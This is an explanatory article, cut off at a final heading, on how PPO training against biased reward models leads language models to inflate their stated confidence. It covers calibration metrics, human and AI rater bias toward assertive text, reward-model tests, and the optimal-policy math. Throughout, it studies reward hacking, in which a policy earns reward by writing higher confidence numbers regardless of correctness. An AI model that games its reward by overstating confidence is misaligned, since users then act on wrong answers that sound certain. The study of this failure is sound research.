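# Reward hacking through inflated stated confidence in PPO training against a learned reward model

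## Stated confidence, reward models and PPO

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises the score it is trained on without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this by overstating their confidence. Developers can ask a model to state its confidence in each answer. They also train the model against a second network, the reward model, which estimates how much people would like a given response. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that claim more certainty, training will tend to make the language model claim more certainty, whether or not its answers become more accurate. Much of the work on this failure uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that changes a model in many small, limited steps.

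Suppose a user asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, and the model replies "Almaty" and adds "Confidence: 9". The capital is now Astana, though the mistake is understandable because Almaty was the capital until 1997. The high confidence score makes the mistake worse, because a 3 might have led the user to check the answer. The format comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose prompt asks for the best response first and then for a number from 0 to 10 after the word "Confidence:".

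### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The 9 is a *stated confidence*, which the model writes as part of its text, like any other character. Many papers call it "verbalised confidence". Words such as "probably" can also express confidence, but they are a poor measure of it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Most experiments ask for a number instead.

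A language model also has a confidence that users never see. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the tokens that make up "Almaty", say 0.55, is the token-probability confidence in that answer. It can differ from the stated "9 out of 10". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can track its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. The token "9" also has its own probability, which is only the chance that the model writes a 9 at that point, and training acts directly on this probability.

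Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide to accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies on both sides and shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the network's internal activity that carries fairly good information about whether the answer is accurate. Stated confidence lies along another direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). If this holds widely, training could raise stated confidence without changing the accuracy signal.

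### From demonstrations to a reward model

Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a network that has learned to continue internet text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but only on the response tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who supplied such demonstrations and the comparisons for the next step. One copy of the fine-tuned model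 is then trained further, and in reinforcement learning it is called the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A second copy, the *reference policy*, stays frozen as a record of the model before that further training.

For the comparisons, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels themselves are quite noisy.

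To build the reward model, developers take a fine-tuned language model and swap its output layer for one that returns a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of pairwise choice, under which the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

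$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce this loss. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

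The loss does not measure whether an answer is true. If labellers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a halting right one, the loss falls when the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. OpenAI's reward models also predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data only 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the Kazakhstan case, the reward model receives the question, "Almaty" and "Confidence: 9" as one string and returns one number, say 0.8, rather than scoring the answer and the confidence separately.

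### How PPO changes the policy

The third step searches for a policy whose responses score well and which stays near the reference policy. In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, $\theta$ is the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the responses that the policy samples for them. The reward model stays fixed. The logarithm compares how probable a response is under the policy with how probable it is under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for this divergence.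 OpenAI added this KL penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

Leng and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.01 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for Mistral-7B. Suppose that after "Almaty. Confidence:" the reference policy writes a 9 with probability 0.2 and the trained policy with probability 0.8. When a 9 comes up, that token adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the log ratio, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ is about 0.014. A one-point gap in score corresponds to a 73% preference, so a penalty this small will deter the change only if the gain in score is also tiny.

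PPO works token by token. Write $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the prompt plus everything before that token, and $T$ for the last position. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives the usual arrangement, in which the KL charge falls on each token and the reward model's score normally arrives only at the end:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

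The symbol $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. A single score at the end gives little indication of which token earned it. PPO therefore trains another network alongside the policy, the value network $V(s_t)$, to predict the total reward still to come, by shrinking the squared difference between its predictions and the observed totals. The *advantage* of a token then measures how much better things went than the value network predicted:

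$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and is often 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate extends. When both are 1, the estimate equals the total reward from position $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$.

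Suppose the value network predicts 0.5 after the policy has written "Almaty. Confidence:". If the policy then writes a 9 and the response scores 0.8, the 9 has an advantage of +0.3, ignoring the KL penalty. If it writes a 5 and the response scores 0.3, the 5 has an advantage of −0.2. "Almaty" is already part of $s_t$, so a good value network's prediction already includes the wrong answer's effect on the score, and the advantage measures the effect of the digit.

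PPO next makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, up to a limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the objective as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

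where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the tokens in a batch and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it generated that batch. The clip function holds the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$; a common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective goes flat once the token is 20% more probable than before, and there is no further gain from pushing it. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens once its probability has dropped by 20%. Everywhere else the update proceeds as normal.

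The limit greatly affects stability. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than random.

PPO's clip limits the incentive to change a token's probability only within each batch. If a stated confidence of 9 starts with probability 0.30, the incentive to raise it in the first batch runs out at 0.36. The next batch starts from 0.36, and six such rounds would bring the probability to about 0.90. Only the KL penalty measures change from the frozen starting model, and that penalty can be very small.

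Several later experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group average replaces PPO's value network, and every token in a response receives the same advantage.

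### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. For example, of a hundred answers marked 9 out of 10, ninety should be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate, as when it is right half the time and always states its confidence as 5 out of 10. Three measures are common in the literature, and an example with ten answers shows how each behaves.

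| Capital of | Answer | Right? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Almaty | no | 9 |
| France | Paris | yes | 9 |
| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 9 |
| Egypt | Cairo | yes | 9 |
| Australia | Canberra | yes | 6 |
| Canada | Ottawa | yes | 6 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 6 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | no | 6 |
| Myanmar | Yangon | no | 3 |
| Tanzania | Dar es Salaam | no | 3 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

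$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. Dividing the stated numbers by ten gives three groups, at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The four answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. The four at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. The two at 0.3 are both wrong, so the gap is 0.3. The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.16$. On real data the ECE changes with the choice of groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

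AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 9 ties with Almaty and is higher than the other four wrong answers, which gives 4.5 points per right answer. Each of the two right answers at 6 is lower than Almaty, ties with two wrong answers and is higher than the other two, which gives 3 points per right answer. The total is 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78. A value of 0.5 would mean that the confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

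The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The squared error is $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ for Paris and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for Almaty. The ten squared errors add up to 2.06, so the score is 0.206, and Almaty accounts for nearly two fifths of it.

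Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.206 |
| One point higher on every answer | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.248 |
| 9 on every answer | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.410 |
| 5 on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Accuracy is 50% in every row. Raising every confidence score by one point does not change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. ECE does depend on the size of the scores, but it is zero, the best possible value, when every answer gets a 5, even though the scores then no longer distinguish Paris from Almaty.

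The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has a true probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for stating $\hat p$ is $(\hat p - q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $\hat p = q$. This property makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, and some researchers have used it as a training reward for that reason. It mixes calibration with accuracy, so a drop in the score can come from better answers as well as from better-calibrated confidence. It is safest to report all three measures alongside accuracy.

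Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. Outside tests suggest that a model's accuracy doesn't show how well calibrated it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

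### The exploit

Training of this kind involves two rewards. The *proxy reward* is the number that the algorithm maximises, here the reward model's score. The *true reward* is what the developers want, here correct answers with stated confidence that matches how often they are correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how the two diverge. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses. Under stronger optimisation, the policy moves towards unusual responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score comes to depend on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone, which are easier to change than the quality of the reasoning.

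The policy can raise its stated confidence from 6 to 9 by changing one token, whereas changing its answer from Almaty to Astana requires a fact it may not have. The reward model cannot check whether the 9 is deserved, because that depends on how often the policy's other 9s are right, and the reward model scores one response at a time without an answer key. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had a *confidence bias*, meaning that they scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence. If the reward model has this bias, PPO can collect the extra score on right and wrong answers alike. This harms users, who see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

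## Why reward models score confident answers higher

A reward model learns from people's choices, so its bias toward confident answers may come from them. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone leads raters to miss factual errors.

### Human raters and assertive text

Hosking and his co-authors had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They varied the style with an added instruction. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more were to use simpler or more complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction. The raters saw only the original prompt and the resulting text.

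One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The groups had to be separate because people who have just looked for errors give quality scores that follow those errors more closely. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs, and the researchers then checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

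| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers' estimate | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for errors in the opposite order to the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive text, which had the most, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

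The researchers' error rates come from 300 outputs across five styles, or roughly 50 to 60 outputs per rate, so some of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither sample size nor length explains why crowdworkers reported errors in about 2% of the assertive outputs when the researchers found them in about 25%.

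Reward models usually learn from overall preferences rather than error counts, and ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since good answers may come across as assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, they estimated that, of all the error types, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. So raters miss many factual errors in confident text, and the errors they do notice have only a modest effect on the score.

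People also rely more on answers that are worded confidently. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and had them choose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is", which express neither certainty nor doubt, about as often as on the certain ones.

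### From preferences to scores

The Bradley–Terry loss turns a habit of this kind into a difference in reward. Suppose labellers compare two responses that differ only in tone, and choose the more confident one with frequency $p$. The loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability equals $p$, which fixes the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores:

$$\sigma(\Delta) = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

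If labellers choose the confident version 60% of the time, the reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. At 75%, the difference is 1.10 points. Even a mild preference among labellers therefore gives confident answers a consistent bonus, provided the reward model can detect a confident tone.

Zhou and colleagues examined datasets that developers use for training and found that annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. They also tested reward models. According to Ulmer and colleagues' summary, plain statements scored higher than statements with a *strengthener*, such as "I'm certain", and statements with a *weakener*, such as "I'm not sure", received negative scores. Only the order of these scores matters, because rewards are relative. When confidence is expressed in words, the bias seems to be mainly a penalty for doubt, with no extra reward for declaring certainty.

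Developers also collect preferences from language models, and these judges can have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions. Each answer had three versions, one plain, one with a strengthener and one with a weakener. The judge also received a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response was correct. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked as correct.

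| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The smaller model rejected more than half of the correct answers when they contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure", even though it had been given the correct answer. The larger model lost only three percentage points. Both did best with plain statements, which is consistent with the ranking Zhou and colleagues found in reward models.

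Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness, regardless of wording. That seems to conflict with the findings of Hosking and colleagues, but the tasks were different. A short trivia answer is easy to compare with a reference, while a long product description may contain many claims that the rater has to look up one by one. Tone probably has more influence when answers are hard to check. Many chatbot answers are hard to check, so the judges' good record on trivia is only partly reassuring.

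### The missing confidence scores

This evidence concerns confidence expressed in words, but the policy in a typical experiment writes a number. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack both prompts that ask for a confidence score and responses that contain one, so the Bradley–Terry loss almost never compares "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2". The reward model still scores both, but it has to extrapolate from other kinds of text.

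The preference for confident answers may come from the wording of ordinary preference data. A reward model that has learned to mark down "I'm not sure" may treat a stated confidence of 2 out of 10 the same way. The underlying language model's training text may also contribute. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several kinds of writing and found that 100 was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain. They also found that strengtheners (expressions of certainty) outnumbered weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) in three of four supervised fine-tuning datasets, though many of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous.

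These explanations are plausible, but none of this work traces a reward model's score for a stated confidence of 9 back to particular training examples. Measuring the size of the effect requires testing the reward model directly.

### Confidence as a fair signal

A reward model might favour confident answers because they are more often right. Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models 284 multiple-choice questions, using many prompts to draw out expressions of confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed uncertainty 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

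This correlation could produce a confidence bonus even if labellers had no liking for confidence at all. Pair a confident answer with a hedged one at random, using those two accuracy rates. The chance that only the confident answer is right is $0.53 \times 0.68 \approx 0.36$, and the chance that only the hedged answer is right is $0.47 \times 0.32 \approx 0.15$. Labellers who always recognise the truth would choose the confident answer in 71% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right. From those pairs, a reward model that could not check the answers would learn a bonus for confidence of

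$$\log\frac{0.36}{0.15} \approx 0.87$$

A bonus for high stated confidence is reasonable when the reward model ranks answers from different writers. It becomes a problem when it also applies to two versions of the same answer that differ only in stated confidence. For example, a response that names Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan is equally wrong with a stated confidence of 2 or 9.

A *matched-pair test* isolates this effect by scoring two copies of one answer that differ only in stated confidence. Write $a$ for the answer, and $h$ and $l$ for a high and a low confidence. The test measures

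$$g(x, a) = r_\phi(x, a, h) - r_\phi(x, a, l)$$

A positive $g$ is desirable when the answer is right, but $g$ should be negative when the answer is wrong, because low stated confidence at least warns the user. A reward model that favors confidence regardless of whether the answer is right will have a positive $g$ in both cases.

A fair judge does not need to know the correct answer to avoid this pattern. Suppose the judge thinks that an answer has probability $q$ of being right and scores each version by its expected Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. For stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is

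$$g = (0.2 - q)^2 - (0.9 - q)^2 = 1.4q - 0.77$$

This is positive only when $q$ is above 0.55. If the judge thinks "Almaty" is probably wrong, the version with the 2 should score higher. A judge who is often unsure will err in both directions, but $g$ should still change sign from one answer to another.

It is reasonable to treat the 9 as evidence and raise $q$ as long as the writer chooses the number based on what they know. That assumption fails if the writer is a policy that earns reward for the number itself.

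### The RewardBench tests

Leng and colleagues ran matched-pair tests on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen response and a rejected one. In three conditions, they put their confidence request before each prompt and appended a confidence score to each response. Scores were random whole numbers, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high confidence. The fourth condition left the data unchanged as a baseline.

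| Condition | The two responses | Which should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected, without confidence scores | Chosen |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with 0–3, rejected with 7–10 | Chosen |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen response with 7–10 and with 0–3 | High confidence |
| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected response with 7–10 and with 0–3 | Low confidence |

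The main tests covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model suitable for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward for each response, based on how much more probable that response has become since training began, so the same test applies.

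On the unchanged data, both models usually scored the chosen response higher. Reversing the confidence scores substantially increased how often the rejected response scored higher. This happens whenever the effect of confidence is larger than the difference in quality. For example, suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.8. If low confidence subtracts 0.3 from the chosen response and high confidence adds 0.3 to the rejected one, the rejected response now scores higher, at 1.1 to 0.9.

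That condition shows that confidence can outweigh quality, but the matched pairs give cleaner evidence because both copies of a response are equal in quality. Both models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was chosen or rejected. A sound reward model could do this for chosen responses, but doing it for rejected ones is much harder to defend, and the fair-signal argument does not predict it.

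The request for a confidence score could have caused the effect by drawing the reward model's attention to the number. Leng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on a wider set of reward models, with and without the request. Every model favoured high confidence when the request was present, though to varying degrees. Without it, the pattern remained but was "more subtle". The request seems to amplify an existing bias, perhaps because it makes clear what the number means. Training on stated confidence normally includes such a request, so the stronger effect is the relevant one.

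RewardBench is limited for this purpose because a rejected response may not be wrong. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected response is a short, fairly sensible description of washing, polishing and vacuuming. Labellers preferred another response, but a confidence of 8 in this one would not be a serious error. A stricter test needs questions with known answers.

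### The 2026 re-test

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *One Bias After Another*. They used more than 27,000 multiple-choice questions from PlausibleQA, BigBench, GSM8K-MC and MMLU, which together cover commonsense reasoning, school mathematics and general knowledge. They tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork family, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. The other two were a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

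For each question, the researchers wrote a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Write $C$ for the correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty. A reward model that is capable of the task should then satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score any correct answer above any wrong one, even when the correct answer is hesitant. This requirement matters most to users. Hedging should also lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

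The results were far from this ordering. The table's second column shows how often the hedged copy of a wrong answer scored higher than the direct copy, as a range over the four question sets. Ideally this would be close to 100%. The third column shows how much less often the right answer beat a direct wrong answer when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
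|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |

The average loss of accuracy was 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark, scored the hedged right answer above the confident wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. The older DeBERTa model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

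Hedging also makes a sentence longer, which may lower its score, since Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models give long answers lower scores. But that finding came from solutions of several hundred words, so a few extra words seem unlikely to account for a loss of 20 or 30 points. Length is almost no issue in the RewardBench tests, because "Confidence: 2" and "Confidence: 9" are equally long.

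On most questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer above the wrong one, but still scored the wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When neither answer was hedged, the right one scored higher roughly 73% of the time. The direct copy of a wrong answer scored above the hedged copy at least 90% of the time. Failure to distinguish wrong answers from right ones therefore does not explain this model's preference for direct wrong answers, though it may explain DeBERTa's.

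Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and compared its scores for direct and hedged copies of the right answer. If the scores reflected the model's uncertainty, the hedged copy would score higher more often on the questions it ranked incorrectly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for directness barely differed between the two groups. It scored the direct copy higher on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly.

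AllenAI-Llama-8B was the one notable exception. On PlausibleQA, it favoured the direct copy 84.6% of the time when its ranking was right, but only 23.5% of the time when its ranking was wrong. It was also the only model to favour hedged wrong answers on any of the four question sets, doing so 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. On the mathematics questions, however, it favoured the direct copy in almost every case. So the bias is not inevitable in reward models, and a result from one set of questions may not hold for another.

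In another experiment, closer to Leng and colleagues' confidence scores, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to an answer and recorded which version scored highest. They used words instead of a scale from 0 to 10 because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the favoured confidence level and whether the answer was correct, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

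| Reward model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

These values, from before any correction, are harder to interpret than the matched pairs because a correlation near zero can come from favouring high confidence almost everywhere or from favouring levels at random. DeBERTa's correlation of 0.001 probably reflects its inability to answer the questions. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation, so the confidence level it favoured was somewhat informative about correctness, but it also had the second-largest penalty for hedging a right answer.

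## How PPO turns a reward bias into inflated confidence

If a reward model scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 5" after the same answer, the policy can earn more reward by writing 9 more often. The size of this shift depends on how large the score difference is relative to the KL penalty. An exact formula gives the shift for an ideal optimiser, and PPO approximates that result.

### The ideal policy

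For one prompt, the training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Consider the distribution that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

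Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective shows that any policy $\pi$ achieves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Now hold the answer $a$ fixed and let only the stated confidence $c$ vary. Suppose that the score is the sum of a part for the answer and a bonus of $b$ for each point of confidence, $r_\phi = q(x,a) + b\,c$. The part $q(x,a)$ is the same for every $c$ and cancels, which leaves

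$$\pi^*(c \mid x, a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x, a)\, e^{b c/\beta}$$

The term that dropped out, $q$, contains everything the reward model has learned about whether the answer is right. PPO therefore pushes stated confidence up equally for "Almaty" and "Astana". The equal bonus is a simplification, but Skywork-Llama-8B came close to this pattern on MMLU in Fein and colleagues' tests.

Some evidence also suggests that networks compute the answer and the stated confidence separately. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity just before a model starts its answer, which feeds directly into the answer's first token. This activity only weakly predicted the confidence the model would later state ($R^2$ around 0.2, against 0.75 just after the answer), and intervening on it did not change the stated confidence. Training could plausibly change the stated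 confidence without changing the answer.

For example, a reference policy might spread its stated confidence evenly over 6 to 10, and the reward model might add a bonus of 0.1 per point. A 10 would then score 0.4 more than a 6. The Bradley–Terry loss produces this gap when labellers choose the more confident version about 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra point of confidence multiplies the probability by $e \approx 2.72$ before normalisation.

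| Stated confidence | Reference policy | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.636 |

Mean confidence rises from 8.0 to about 9.45 while the answers stay the same. The KL divergence is about 0.61 nats. The policy gains 0.145 in reward and loses 0.061 to the KL penalty, so the change raises its objective by 0.084.

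A $\beta$ of 0.1 is a fairly strong penalty. Leng and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.05, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| $\beta$ | Probability of a 10 | Mean confidence | KL (nats) | Reward gained | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 8.20 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 9.45 | 0.61 | 0.145 | 0.061 |
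| 0.05 | 0.86 | 9.84 | 1.15 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 10.00 | 1.61 | 0.200 | 0.016 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy puts nearly all the probability on 10, and the penalty is smaller than at 0.1 even though the policy has moved much further. Always writing 10 incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 5$, which shrinks with $\beta$, while the reward gained stays at 0.2. On TruthfulQA, Leng and colleagues found an especially high density on the number 10 at the confidence position after PPO, which gives some support to the predicted concentration on 10.

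Only the ratio $b/\beta$ matters in these calculations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train very different policies. If every reward, including the confidence bonus, grows tenfold, a benchmark that records only rankings will not detect the change.

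### The price of a right answer

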